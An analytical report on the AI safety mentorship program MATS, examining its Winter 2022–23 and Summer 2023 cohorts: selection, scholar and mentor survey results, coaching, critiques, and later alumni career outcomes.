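# What MATS reported about its Winter 2022–23 and Summer 2023 cohorts

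## The two cohorts, how they were selected, and what was published about them

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS) is a research mentorship program, based mainly in Berkeley, California, for people entering AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the work in that field is called alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. MATS places newcomers, whom it used to call scholars and now calls fellows, with experienced researchers who supervise them for about two months. In its early years, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ran the program jointly, so it was called SERI MATS. The first program ran in Winter 2021–22, the third in Winter 2022–23, and the fourth in Summer 2023.

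### How the program works

People apply to a stream, the group of scholars working under one mentor or research agenda. Those accepted start with a remote Training Phase of four to six weeks, in which they study the field and their mentor's area within it. The Research Phase that follows consists of about two months of full-time research, mostly in a shared office in Berkeley. Scholars who want to continue can then apply for an Extension Phase of about four months, with less supervision. In Summer 2023, every scholar also had to submit a Scholar Research Plan halfway through the Research Phase. The plan had to name a threat model (a way AI could do serious harm), give a theory of change (how the work is supposed to reduce that harm) and lay out a project.

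The fullest early statement of MATS's theory of change is in the announcement of its second program, SERI MATS's *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). The organizers believed that many people could become alignment researchers but were held back by a lack of mentors, peers or financial security, or by aversion to the risk. A program can supply money, housing and company more easily than experienced researchers, and the organizers named mentor time as their limiting constraint. For that reason, they wrote, "We'd rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

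Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) wrote in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that they also believed the expected impact of scholars is long-tailed, so that a few people account for most of the good the program does. When a commenter asked which scholars and research outputs those were, the team replied that the top one to five scholars might plausibly be responsible for most of the impact, but that nobody could judge this until three to twelve months after a program ends. This premise and the earlier one are both beliefs that the organizers did not support with measurements. If the long-tail premise is right, an average score across sixty scholars is weak evidence of whether the program worked.

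### Which documents exist

MATS published a long, detailed retrospective on Summer 2023 in December 2023. Searches turn up no counterpart for Winter 2022–23. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, is easy to mistake for one, but it describes the fifth program, which came after Summer 2023 and had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. The organizers also advertised the Winter 2022–23 cohort as "Winter 2022", which adds to the confusion. In April 2023 they said they would soon publish findings from a post-mortem on that winter's coaching service, but searches don't turn up that publication either. The available sources on the cohort are a call for applications, a short page on MATS's website, and scattered remarks in later posts and comment threads.

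The survey results in the retrospective are therefore from Summer 2023. Many are given as a Net Promoter Score (NPS), which is the percentage of respondents answering 9 or 10 on a ten-point scale minus the percentage answering 6 or below. The score ranges from −100 to +100. If five scholars rate a workshop 9 and five rate it 7, the average is 8 and the NPS is +50. If all ten rate it 8, the average is still 8 but the NPS is 0. Companies use the NPS to measure how likely customers are to recommend a product, and Rocket and colleagues asked scholars how likely they were to recommend MATS. They also computed an NPS for how strongly mentors supported their scholars' research continuing. The cut-offs are harder to justify for that question, since a mentor who answers 7 may well be enthusiastic.

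### Winter 2022–23

Applications for this cohort closed on 24 October 2022. In its call, SERI MATS (2022) described an ideal applicant who knew the field about as well as a graduate of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, had done technical research, preferably at postgraduate level, and strongly wanted a career in alignment. Applicants answered questions that each mentor had written, some of them hard. They could also propose an agenda with no mentor attached, but were less likely to be accepted that way. Training took 10 to 20 hours a week for six weeks from 7 November, and the Berkeley phase ran full time from 3 January to 24 February 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports much independent AI safety work, offered $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the Berkeley phase.

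MATS's website lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors for the cohort. Ryan Kidd, now one of MATS's two executive directors, gave the number of fellows as 57 in a comment under the next call for applications, SERI MATS (2023). Neither MATS nor Kidd specified which phase of the program the number refers to. At least one mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, dropped trainees that winter before the move to Berkeley, so if 58 people reached the Research Phase, more than 58 started. Rocket and colleagues quote one of the trainees Nanda dropped, Jay Bailey, who valued the training anyway.

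The mentor count is also slightly uncertain. SERI MATS advertised 17 mentors by name, not including Lee Sharkey, but the retrospective lists him as a mentor returning from that winter. The line-up must have changed after the call, so the 17 on the website may be the advertised number rather than the final one.

The published record describes what scholars did in some detail, but gives outsiders little basis for judging the teaching. Scholars ran study groups on mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a neural network), linear algebra and learning theory, gave weekly lightning talks, and attended workshops on research tools, technical writing and research strategy. The one detailed outside criticism came from a forum user working from the published seminar list, who complained in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) that the seminars barely touched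 on philosophy of science or research strategy. MATS replied that it had held several strategy workshops and offered one-to-one coaching on the subject. The critic was largely satisfied, and remarked that this "was not visible from the outside".

The coaching came from Scholar Support, a team that MATS introduced that winter. Its staff held optional one-to-one meetings with scholars to plan research, get past obstacles and discuss careers or working habits. Scholars needed this extra help because mentors had only an hour or two a week for each of them. A struggling scholar also has a reason to hide problems from mentors, because mentors decide who advances and may be asked to vouch for scholars to funders.

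In *Air-gapping evaluation and support*, published a week before the Berkeley phase began, Kidd (2022) argued for separating the two roles. Evaluators look for a person's flaws and supporters help mend them, and both work best with full information. But people will not confide a damaging fact to a supporter who might pass it on. An employee with a drug problem will avoid a counselor who reports to the employer, so the problem goes untreated and the employer is no better off. Kidd doubted that promises of leniency from evaluators would ever convince people, and so recommended confidential supporters with no part in the evaluation. For this reason, MATS did not share what scholars told Scholar Support with mentors or other evaluators. Kidd held up the community health team of the Centre for Effective Altruism as a model, but a commenter objected that the team was not in fact separate in this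 way.

Some of the cohort went on to an extension in London. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* (2023) records a $245,000 grant for it to the AI company Conjecture, MATS's partner there. MATS did not publish how many scholars took part in the extension. For the winter cohort, it also did not publish the number of applicants, an acceptance rate, a breakdown by education, satisfaction scores or mentors' ratings. Its website names notable alumni, including Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation organization Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, who founded the research group Timaeus. Under a long-tailed theory of impact, such cases are the ones to look for. But they are also the ones a program would pick to advertise, and without figures for the other fifty-odd scholars, they cannot support an estimate of how the cohort did.

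### Summer 2023

Rocket and colleagues report 461 applicants, of whom mentors admitted 69 (15%) to the Training Phase. Sixty went on to the Research Phase, 50 in person and 10 remotely. The nine who did not continue came mostly from two streams whose mentors had warned trainees in advance of a second cut and based it mainly on a research sprint at the end of training. Of the 60, 33 applied for the Extension Phase and 25 were accepted. The organizers considered mentors' endorsements, grades on the Scholar Research Plan, and whether the scholar had already won outside funding. They treated such funding as an independent opinion on the research.

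The 15% acceptance rate is an average across mentors, whose individual rates ran from 0% to 31%. The mentor at 0% found no applicant good enough. Most mentors set their own tests, and some were long. One asked applicants to spend two to four hours writing questions that chatbots trained on human feedback would tend to give friendly but wrong answers to, and another two to four hours recording themselves testing models on those questions. Another asked for about ten hours of work, and at most twenty, on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, which applicants weren't expected to solve. Researcher Owain Evans's stream had no mentor questions, according to a comment under the SERI MATS call.

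The organizers accepted that tests like these would put off some promising people, but defended them as necessary to distinguish very good applicants from good ones. They later concluded that some of the scholars they admitted had not been worth the mentoring they received. Rocket and colleagues don't report what became of the 392 applicants who were turned away, so we can't tell how many strong researchers the selection process lost.

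About 37% of the cohort had a bachelor's degree or less, 40% had a master's degree or were studying for one, and 23% had a doctorate or were working towards one. About a third were students.

Ten of the 15 mentors had returned from the winter cohort, including Nanda, Evans, Evan Hubinger and Victoria Krakovna. The organizers chose mentors by considering how much each person's research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what the field might learn from exploring it, how experienced the person was, and what the person would do without MATS. The organizers turned down only about two people who offered to mentor.

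Funding limited the number of scholars that summer. Each mentor named a maximum, and the organizers then, in effect, assigned places one at a time to wherever the next scholar would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get all four places requested before a less experienced one got any, while a new mentor's first scholar might take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth. This seems to conflict with the claim that mentor time is the scarce input. If mentors were willing to take more scholars than MATS could pay for, as the description implies, then funding was at least partly the binding limit in Summer 2023. Both limits can exist at once, since a mentor who has agreed to take six scholars still has limited time for each, but they require different remedies.

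### The worry about growing the field too fast

Between the two cohorts, MATS also faced doubts about whether programs like it should exist at this scale. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a later forum post, mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against "mass movement building" in AI safety because it would dilute the field's quality. In May, Kidd (2023) addressed three such criticisms in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* and called them real and important.

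One concern was that the field had too few jobs and too little funding for everyone being trained. Kidd answered that alumni were creating places to work, and named three new teams: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Kidd also predicted that more funders and employers would arrive as interest in AI grew, and counted alumni who went back to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work or built skills for later. The three teams are solid evidence that some alumni create jobs, though Kidd did not say how many. The growth in funding was only a forecast, and MATS itself was short of money within weeks. The last reply defines success so broadly that a shortage of jobs could hardly count against the program. Better evidence came a year later, when 78% of the 72 respondents to MATS's alumni survey said they were working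 on alignment, some of them independently rather than in a job.

Critics also feared that MATS would draw people into AI who then went to work on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Kidd mainly answered that most scholars were headed for AI anyway, because the median scholar was a master's or doctoral student in a technical subject and only 10% were undergraduates. The Summer 2023 figures loosely fit this description. The median scholar had or was pursuing a master's degree, but only about 20% of the cohort were graduate students at the time. Studying a technical subject also doesn't mean that someone plans to work in AI. When asked what they might have done that summer without MATS, 41% of scholars selected a job at a tech company, and one mentioned supporting capabilities research.

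Kidd also said that MATS recruited mainly within AI safety circles, paid less than an industry internship and required background knowledge of the field. The recruitment figures came from 381 people who had filled in an interest form, not from the people admitted. In a comment under the post, MATS added that it had just expanded its advertising to Twitter, YouTube and TikTok but had not yet seen a flood of applicants from those sites. But both calls for applications list the background knowledge as part of the ideal applicant's profile, then encourage people without it to apply.

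Kidd judged that one additional median MATS scholar working on safety would offset five to ten additional median capabilities researchers, reasoning that most capabilities work is irrelevant and that safety has more easy problems left. Even if one cohort produced five capabilities researchers, which Kidd thought very unlikely, they would then cancel out at most one safety researcher. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratio is a guess. It also compares median researchers, while MATS holds that a few exceptional researchers have most of the impact. If that is true in safety, it is presumably true in capabilities, and one exceptional scholar who went into capabilities could do enough harm to change the conclusion.

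The remaining worry was that scholars might absorb their mentors' assumptions without examining them. Kidd replied that MATS told scholars to "download but don't defer", that they spent far more time with peers than with mentors, and that several had switched mentors. Scholars also had to defend a threat model in writing. MATS mixed scholars from different streams in housing and in discussion groups for Alignment 201, a more advanced sequel to the AGI Safety Fundamentals course.

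These measures are sensible, but some worked less well than intended in Summer 2023. About a quarter of scholars went to none of the Alignment 201 groups and only around 15% went to all four, partly because some mentors told them to give the course low priority. Some mentors said the same about the Scholar Research Plan. SERI MATS had also written in 2022 that, for the first few months, it was generally more excited about scholars working on a mentor's agenda than on their own. That may well be the best way to learn research, and a program built around scarce mentors could hardly do otherwise, but it makes some deference to mentors part of the design. Whether scholars grow out of that deference can only be judged from their later work.

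## What scholars said in the Summer 2023 surveys

MATS surveyed the Summer 2023 scholars at the beginning and end of the Research Phase, which finished on 1 September. The answers show what scholars thought of the program just after going through it, and what they thought they had gained.

The questions that appeared in both surveys covered scholars' knowledge of the field, professional contacts, obstacles to a career in alignment, and confidence about applying for grants. Scholars couldn't see their earlier answers when they answered again. Questions about satisfaction, technical skill and research judgment appeared only in the final survey. MATS also ran optional surveys about individual events, and some of these drew very few replies. Rocket and colleagues don't state in the text of the retrospective how many of the 60 scholars completed the final survey.

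MATS had no comparison group. Anyone who spends two months on AI safety research will probably learn something, and a survey of participants alone can't show how much the program added. The 392 rejected applicants, particularly those who narrowly missed a place, could have served as a rough comparison. They would have been an imperfect match because mentors had turned them down, but their answers would have given some idea of how much similar people progress over a summer without MATS.

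### Satisfaction with the program

Scholars rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to a friend or colleague at 8.9 out of 10 on average, and nobody answered below 6. The net promoter score (NPS) was +69, so at least 69% of respondents answered 9 or 10. Scholars rated mentors 8.0 on average (NPS +29). Those who had used Scholar Support, the confidential coaching service, at least once rated it 7.9 on average (NPS +28).

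The Alignment 201 course received the lowest ratings, with an average of 6.8 and an NPS of −18, meaning that more scholars rated it 6 or below than 9 or 10. Scholars disagreed in their written comments about what should change. One found the group's conversations too basic, while another wanted a slower pace. One liked the articles that the facilitator recommended, and another would have preferred academic papers. Several credited their facilitator with much of the course's value. The cohort ranged from people without a degree to people with doctorates, so a better syllabus alone would probably not have satisfied everyone.

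The high overall score for the program is encouraging, but it's weak evidence about the research. Scholars had been selected competitively and received a stipend of $40 an hour, and most had spent the summer among people who shared their interests. They could easily have been delighted with all this and still have produced little useful work. A commenter under the post by Rocket, Gil and colleagues made a similar point, saying that a decision to donate would depend mainly on whether the research was good and whether the program produced people who had an impact, and less on average survey ratings.

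MATS also collected ratings for its 23 guest seminars, on a scale where 10 meant that a talk had significantly changed the scholar's plans. The 11 in-person seminars scored 0.9 points higher than the 11 remote ones (the other was hybrid). If format made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.0088). Rocket and colleagues were cautious about attributing the gap to format, because whether speakers could come in person depended largely on whether they lived in the Bay Area, and scholars chose which talks to attend. A couple of scholars also gave seminars and were rated well even compared with experienced researchers, though they were speaking to their friends and housemates.

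### How much of the value came from mentors

Of the scholars surveyed, 61% said that at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. Many of the other 39% still rated their mentor highly.

These answers are compatible because the rating measures how good the mentor was, while the percentage measures the mentor's share of the program's total benefit. If a mentor gives a scholar 10 units of benefit and the rest of the program adds 2, the mentor accounts for 83% of the total. If the rest adds 30, the same mentor accounts for only 25%. Rocket and colleagues explain the spread this way, citing the high value some scholars placed on their peers and the wider Berkeley research community.

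A scholar who gave their mentor 90% of the credit had benefited from talking through the research and having small misconceptions corrected. Another, who gave 20%, described a mentor who introduced the team to a few people, mostly listened, reviewed their paper and arranged an outside review. The percentages are probably quite noisy. Rocket and colleagues print almost the same sentence of praise twice, once next to 65% and once next to 40%. This may be a copying error, or two teammates may have submitted a shared answer, in which case they agreed about their mentor but gave percentages 25 points apart.

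The organizers also compared scholars who rated their mentors equally well. Those who gave mentors more of the credit were more likely to say they would otherwise have worked at an alignment organization that summer. The organizers inferred that people with connections in the field had less to gain from the Berkeley community. Scholars who gave mentors less of the credit tended to report more improvement in developing theories of change and more productive hours from coaching. The organizers took this to mean that coaching and the theory-of-change exercises were important sources of value apart from mentorship.

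That is plausible, but Rocket and colleagues don't report how strong the patterns were or how many others they checked, and with at most 60 people a few patterns will appear by chance. The link with coaching is also partly a result of the question's format, because the shares of value had to add up to 100%. Anyone who assigned a large share to coaching had less left to assign to a mentor.

Scholars' experiences of mentoring differed. About a quarter had complete control over their research direction, about a quarter were assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between. Around half said their mentor discussed only high-level questions, while the other half had mentors who were more involved in implementation details. Mentors also fell into two groups by how much time they spent communicating with scholars each week, but those who spent more time weren't consistently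 the ones who went into detail.

### What scholars thought they had learned

MATS wanted scholars to develop depth (technical skill in their own area), breadth (knowledge of the wider field) and taste (good judgment about what to work on). It measured breadth differently from depth and taste.

| Skill | What scholars rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Their understanding of major alignment organizations' agendas, at the start and again at the end. A 10 meant that a researcher at any of them would consider the scholar fluent in its agenda. | Rise of 1.75 |
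| Technical skill | Their improvement, at the end only. A 1 meant no improvement compared with the summer they would otherwise have had, and a 10 meant significant improvement. | 7.2 |
| Iterating on research direction | Their improvement, at the end only, from 1 (no change) to 10 (significant increase). | 6.9 |
| Developing a theory of change | Their improvement, at the end only, from 1 (no change) to 10 (a substantially more developed model). | 5.9 |

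The summary at the top of the retrospective gives 7.0 rather than 6.9 for research direction, presumably by mistake. It also describes the gain in breadth as "slight" and the gains in technical skill and research direction as "moderate". These numbers can't support the conclusion that scholars improved less in breadth.

The same improvement can produce different numbers depending on how a survey asks about it. A scholar who rates their own technical skill at 5 in July and 7 in September has gained 2 points, but if asked only in September how much they improved, they could reasonably answer 7 out of 10. The scales also have different limits. Someone who starts at 8 can rise by only 2 points, but can still rate their improvement at 10. Someone who gets worse will show a fall on the before-and-after measure, but the lowest answer on the other scale is "no change".

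MATS used the before-and-after format for all four skills with the next cohort, and Rocket and colleagues reported average gains of 1.25 to 1.93 points, with the largest gain in breadth. That cohort was a different group in a modified program, so its figures can't be applied to the summer cohort. But they show that a 7.2 on one kind of question and a 1.75 on the other could easily reflect similar amounts of learning.

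Each format has its own bias. People who know little about a subject are poor judges of how little they know, and training can raise their standards along with their ability. Their later ratings then understate what they learned, a problem known as response shift bias. Asking people to look back avoids this, but *Communication skills training and the conceptual structure of empathy among medical students*, a study of 295 students in Japan, warns that memory can mislead people and that participants tend to assume they must have learned something. The questions MATS asked only at the end are open to these biases.

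Response shift may not matter much in practice. *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results* compared how medical students rated themselves at the start with how they later rated their earlier selves. The retrospective ratings were slightly lower, but the choice of baseline changed the calculated gain by only about 3%. If something similar holds for AI safety, the 1.75 is slightly too low.

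Two scholars rated the breadth of their understanding a point lower at the end than at the start. Rocket and colleagues suggested that these scholars had rated themselves inconsistently, or had realized that they knew less at the start than they had thought. A commenter who had been through MATS suggested that their understanding may really have got worse. The program had led this person to concentrate on a few areas and read less about the rest of the field. People also forget things, and research agendas change. The commenter guessed that a researcher's understanding of the major agendas gets worse in many two-month periods, though one would still want the average to rise.

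A member of the MATS team agreed that forgetting was a good candidate, because scholars had answered the initial survey just after finishing Alignment 201, a course designed for breadth. Their starting scores already included anything they had learned during the Training Phase, the part of the program that aimed most directly at breadth, so the average of 1.75 covers only the Research Phase.

Some scholars described how they had improved. One wrote of going from "very rudimentary ML skills to reasonable researcher skills". Another had stopped assuming that every question worth asking about a paper already had an answer. A third said that talking with other scholars all day sped up research iteration "perhaps by a factor of 3".

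### The summer they would otherwise have had

To answer the technical-skill question, scholars had to compare their summer at MATS with the one they would have had without it. When MATS asked what that other summer would have involved, 50% chose independent research, 46% independent study and 41% a job at a tech company. Scholars could choose more than one answer. Thirteen, ten of them students, said they would probably have done research under another mentor.

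The difference MATS made must have varied a great deal between scholars. Without MATS, one would have been writing a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics. Another would have done the same internship remotely with the same mentor, but doubted that it would have been productive, so what MATS added for that scholar was the environment.

In an optional survey, 17 of the 60 scholars compared their summer at MATS with what they would have done otherwise. Nine said they would have spent their time "somewhat less usefully" without MATS, and eight said "much less usefully". Scholars who had a good experience may have been more likely to respond. Those who responded also had to guess how the alternative would have gone, just after spending two months on the program they had chosen.

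### Contacts, obstacles and grants

Scholars reported how many alignment professionals they would feel comfortable asking for advice or support, and the median change over the Research Phase was +4.5. They also estimated how many people they could approach about collaborating on a project. That number rose on average by 6.0 according to the body of the retrospective, or 5 according to its summary. Answers varied widely, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 6.8.

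The summary describes these results as scholars "making" connections and "meeting" potential collaborators, but the questions don't support that reading, because MATS had told scholars to count everyone they could contact, including people they hadn't met through the program. A scholar who met nobody new but became less shy would therefore show an increase. One respondent went from 0 to 999, explaining that at the start there was no one they felt able to message and now they could message anyone. Rocket and colleagues sensibly left this person out of the graphs, since with 50 respondents that one answer would have added about 20 to the average. Another respondent went from 30 contacts to 20, which the organizers attributed to inconsistent estimates.

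MATS also asked scholars what obstacles they faced to a successful career in alignment research. Most obstacles were less common answers at the end than at the start, but publication record and software engineering experience became more common. At the end, 75% of scholars named their publication record, making it the most common answer. Rocket and colleagues noted in their report on the next cohort that the increase for software engineering was small enough to be due to chance.

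Scholars' publication records could not have shrunk over the summer, so the increase in scholars who considered theirs an obstacle must come from a change in how they saw their situation. The organizers suggested that some had underestimated the obstacle, had dealt with more pressing ones, or had turned to careers where publications count for more. Some of the obstacles that became less common may also have changed mainly in scholars' minds. Two months is also very little time to publish anything. Some mentors told scholars not to worry about output and to change direction often to develop taste, and MATS expected first papers to come out of the Extension Phase.

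The clearest change was in confidence about writing grant proposals. At the start, 70% of scholars felt unconfident or very unconfident, and by the end 80% felt confident or very confident. The program gave them a good deal of practice. Many reused parts of their Scholar Research Plan in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund, and one of its grantmakers, Thomas Larsen, ran a workshop on how the fund makes decisions. Self-report is less of a problem here because MATS wanted to measure confidence itself, and a change this large is unlikely to be noise. However, higher confidence does not show that the proposals improved.

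### What scholars thought coaching was worth

Scholar Support's five coaches held 197 meetings with 49 scholars that summer, for a total of 160 hours. Fourteen scholars went only once, while ten accounted for half the hours. Those ten averaged about eight hours each, and the other 39 about two. Among the 28 who left written feedback, the most commonly mentioned benefits were career planning (28%) and help setting priorities (25%).

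MATS checked whether coaches were just doing what mentors would have done with more time. Only 15% of scholars thought their mentor could have provided nearly all of the value they got from coaching, while 50% said some of it and 35% said little or none. Most scholars (55%) said their mentor would probably or definitely not have given them more time if asked. Scholars' views therefore support the case for having coaches.

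Rocket and colleagues also tried to measure the benefit of coaching, using two questions from the productivity coach Lynette Bye's *Effective Altruism Coaching 2020 Annual Review* (2020). One was how many extra productive hours scholars had gained from coaching over the previous eight weeks. The median was 8 hours, or about one a week, and the average was 22. The answers totaled 658 hours, which implies that about 30 people responded.

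The summary reports that "the average scholar" gained 22 hours, but this is the average for roughly 30 of the 49 scholars who used the service. The 658 hours gained come to 11 per scholar across all 60. That figure is too low if coaching also helped some scholars who didn't respond, though they may well have gained less.

The other question was how large a grant, given in place of coaching, would have left scholars equally happy. The average was $3,705 and the median $750. One scholar answered $40,000 and, when asked, confirmed that it wasn't a typo, citing help with project selection, career advice and support during difficulties. If about 30 people answered this question too, that one answer makes up more than a third of the total, and the average without it is about $2,450. That is still more than three times the median, so there must have been other large answers.

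The median better shows what a typical respondent got out of coaching, while the average is the natural choice for estimating the total benefit. An organization that expects a few people to account for most of its impact has reason not to discard extreme answers, but keeping them makes the estimate depend heavily on one person's guess about a hypothetical grant.

Bye's own results are a further reason for caution. Bye's clients valued four coaching sessions at an average of $6,857 in grant money, with answers ranging from $80 to $100,000, but at an average of only $774 if they were paying themselves. Fewer clients answered the second question, so the groups don't match exactly, but that alone is unlikely to explain a ninefold gap. The average value in grant money had also risen by 351% since Bye's previous evaluation in 2019, while the median had risen by only 25%. A few very large answers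 probably explain most of that difference.

The question about hours had better support. Bye got 25 hours a month from clients' estimates of the hours they had gained, and 28 from the difference between the total hours they reported before and after coaching. Both figures are self-reported, and Bye warned that they could be inflated if satisfied clients were more likely to respond. MATS's survey, with about 30 respondents, had the same risk.

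The benefits of Community Health were even more concentrated. This was a separate service in which a Community Manager helped with conflicts, emotional support and referrals to medical care. About 15% of scholars accounted for most of the meetings. The median scholar gained no productive hours from it, but scholars gained 202 hours in total. The median improvement in mental health was 2%, excluding one scholar who reported 1,000%. One scholar who was "freaked out" twice during the program said the Community Manager made things much better both times. Others had hardly used the service but were glad to know it was there.

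## How mentors and graders rated the scholars, and what alumni reported later

MATS also asked the Summer 2023 mentors to rate each of their scholars on four qualities. With those ratings in mind, mentors then said how strongly they supported the scholar's research continuing. Rocket and colleagues report these averages, all out of 10:

| What mentors rated | Average | What the scores meant |
|---|---|---|
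| Technical skill in the scholar's research direction | 7.0 | 10: world class. 5: average for a researcher in the area. 1: complete novice. |
| Understanding of major alignment organizations' agendas | 6.7 | 10: a researcher at any of them would consider the scholar fluent in its agenda. 1: complete novice. |
| Research taste (iterating on a direction independently) | 7.1 | 10: could lead a research team. 7: can typically find and pursue fruitful directions alone. 5: can tell when stuck, but may not find a better direction. 1: needs significant guidance. |
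| Motivation | 8.9 | 10: improving AI-related outcomes is by far the main motivation. 5: partly motivated, but might switch focus if it became too inconvenient. 1: works in alignment by coincidence. |
| Support for the research continuing | 8.1 | 10: very disappointed if it stopped. 5: on the fence. 1: fine if it stopped. |

If mentors used these scales as written, they thought the average scholar had better technical skills than the average researcher in the same area and could typically find a promising direction without help. These are high ratings for a group in which more than a third had no degree above a bachelor's. Competitive selection explains part of this. Some of the research areas were also so new that the average researcher in them can't have had much experience. And some mentors probably treated 7 as a respectable score without thinking much about its definition.

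The averages describe how good scholars were but don't measure how much they had improved. Rocket and colleagues report no mentor ratings from the start of the program, so a program that chose able people and taught them nothing could have got the same scores. MATS asked scholars to rate their own breadth on almost the same scale, which would have allowed a direct comparison with their mentors' ratings, but the retrospective gives scholars' scores only as a change over the summer.

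Rocket and colleagues also warn that mentors had different standards and that some didn't answer. With only 15 mentors, one person's habits can affect the result. If a mentor with eight scholars scored each of them two points too high, the average for 60 scholars would rise by almost 0.3. Mentors who had a disappointing summer may also have been less inclined to fill in the survey. Mentors' endorsements helped decide who entered the Extension Phase, so a mentor who wanted to keep a scholar had a reason to rate that scholar generously.

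### The headline figure of 94%

According to the retrospective's summary, mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of scholars. In the comments under the post by Rocket and colleagues, a reader, Vaniver, objected that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure meant something closer to 6% of scholars failing than to 94% succeeding. Vaniver allowed that these mentors might be tougher raters than most, and asked how many scores were 9 or above. MATS replied that 18% of projects had received a 10 and 28% a 9, for a total of 46%.

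One commenter thought 46% was a good result but felt the summary was "trying to oversell me on something". A MATS mentor then wrote that many of the scholars they had scored at 7 or 8 excited them, and that they were reluctant to go higher without an obvious reason.

So for at least one mentor, a 7 could mean enthusiasm. Another mentor may have followed the scale more literally, where a 7 is closer to "on the fence" than to "very disappointed". Since 48% of the scores were 7s and 8s, readers can't tell whether mentors were keen or lukewarm about nearly half the cohort. The 46% figure is safer to quote because a 9 or 10 almost certainly means strong support.

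Rocket and colleagues give the net promoter score for this question as +38, but the percentages in the comments give 46 − 6 = 40. Rounding doesn't quite explain the gap, because the lowest score consistent with the rounded percentages is 38.5. The mismatch is trivial, though, since changing one rating from a 9 to an 8 in a group of about 60 moves the score by almost two points.

During the argument, a commenter noticed that the percentages didn't fit the published graph. MATS found that the graph had cut off the scores of 10, and replaced the graph. After this exchange, MATS also added the ratings of skill, breadth, taste and motivation, which it had left out of the retrospective to keep it short, but it kept the 94% in the summary.

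### Grades for plans and talks

MATS graded two pieces of work that summer. One was the Scholar Research Plan, which a staff member and seven alumni marked against a rubric. The average score was 74 out of 100. Scholars tended to lose the most points on the threat model and the theory of change, and did better on the project plan.

This fits the scholars' own view that they had improved less at developing a theory of change than at other skills. It may also reflect the deference to mentors that critics worried about, since a scholar who takes on a mentor's project may be able to describe the next experiments well but not explain why the project would make AI safer.

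A simpler possible explanation is that many scholars didn't try very hard. The grades mattered mainly for admission to the Extension Phase, and 27 of the 60 scholars never applied for it. Others had already secured funding and expected the plan to count for little. Some mentors told scholars to get on with their research instead. A scholar in a hurry would presumably write up the existing project and skimp on the sections that needed new thought.

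The Research Phase ended with a day-long symposium at which scholars gave ten-minute talks to one another and to members of the Berkeley AI safety community. Peers graded the talks, with 50 points for "What", 30 for "Why" and 20 for "Style". The average was 86, which was 12 points higher than for the plans, but this doesn't mean the talks were better, because the rubrics and graders were different and scholars were grading their friends.

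### What the scholars worked on

About a third of the symposium projects involved evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) or demonstrations (examples of how they can go wrong), and about a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. Some projects belonged to more than one category, and the symposium did not include every scholar's work.

A commenter saw this mix as partial confirmation that MATS was concentrating on projects with quick feedback and legible results, at the expense of more speculative and neglected ones. The commenter called this "Goodhart-ing", meaning that people who pursue a measurable target tend to lose sight of what they wanted it to measure. Evaluations suit a two-month program because they produce something to show at the end, while a new theory of how an AI system forms goals may produce nothing for years.

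Ryan Kidd disagreed. MATS was mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, which deals with systems built by methods like today's, and Kidd thought projects that often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. MATS supported speculative work as a hedge and for what the field might learn from it. Kidd's examples of such work from that summer included agent foundations, the largely mathematical study of goal-directed systems, and activation engineering, in which researchers steer a model by changing its internal activity as it runs.

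When asked what the shares should have been, the critic tentatively suggested half the actual figures or less. Evaluations, demonstrations and interpretability made up 53% of the total if no project fell into both categories, so the disagreement was over whether these areas should have about half of the places or about a quarter. Data from the program could not settle this, because the answer depends on which research will reduce the risk from AI.

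Kidd also conceded that the choice of mentors depended partly on what funders wanted, which strengthens the criticism. MATS was looking for more varied funding to support more speculative work. Kidd largely agreed with the funders' priorities, but the mix evidently didn't reflect only MATS's own judgment of what was most valuable. It also depended on who offered to mentor, though MATS decided how many scholars each mentor got.

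### What alumni reported

When a commenter asked for the program's best research and most promising scholars, MATS didn't name any. It said it expected to have more impact through scholars' later careers than through their research during the program, and that it hoped to publish a report on careers within a few months.

The commenter agreed that careers mattered more, but said research is easier to judge and gives some indication of how a career will go. If a cohort produced no useful original work, that would be a reason to consider changing the program. The commenter accepted that good research can also be misleading, since a mentor may have given the scholar a ready-made project.

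The report on careers came out in October 2024. MATS had surveyed alumni of its first four programs earlier that year, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of those, 78% were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, 49% in jobs or internships and 29% as independent alignment researchers.

The 46% response rate implies that there were about 157 alumni, of whom about 56 said they were working on alignment and 85 didn't respond. The true share working on alignment could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to be working on alignment, the share would be about 57%.

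MATS did not separate the results by cohort. The two cohorts of 2023 had up to 118 scholars, so they probably make up most of the 157 alumni, though not necessarily most of the respondents. A few answers show when the respondent attended. One person was turning an idea from "MATS 3.1", the extension that followed Winter 2022–23, into a doctoral project at Imperial College London. Another, who attended in 2023, would have preferred to wait until 2024 and learn more machine learning first.

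Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research. The most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong (45%), a forum that many AI safety researchers use. Important work appears there, but anyone can post, so the 68% isn't comparable to a publication rate for journals or conferences. MATS also reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. This figure is hard to use because it combines two very different answers. Only 8% said MATS had made their publication's quality "much higher".

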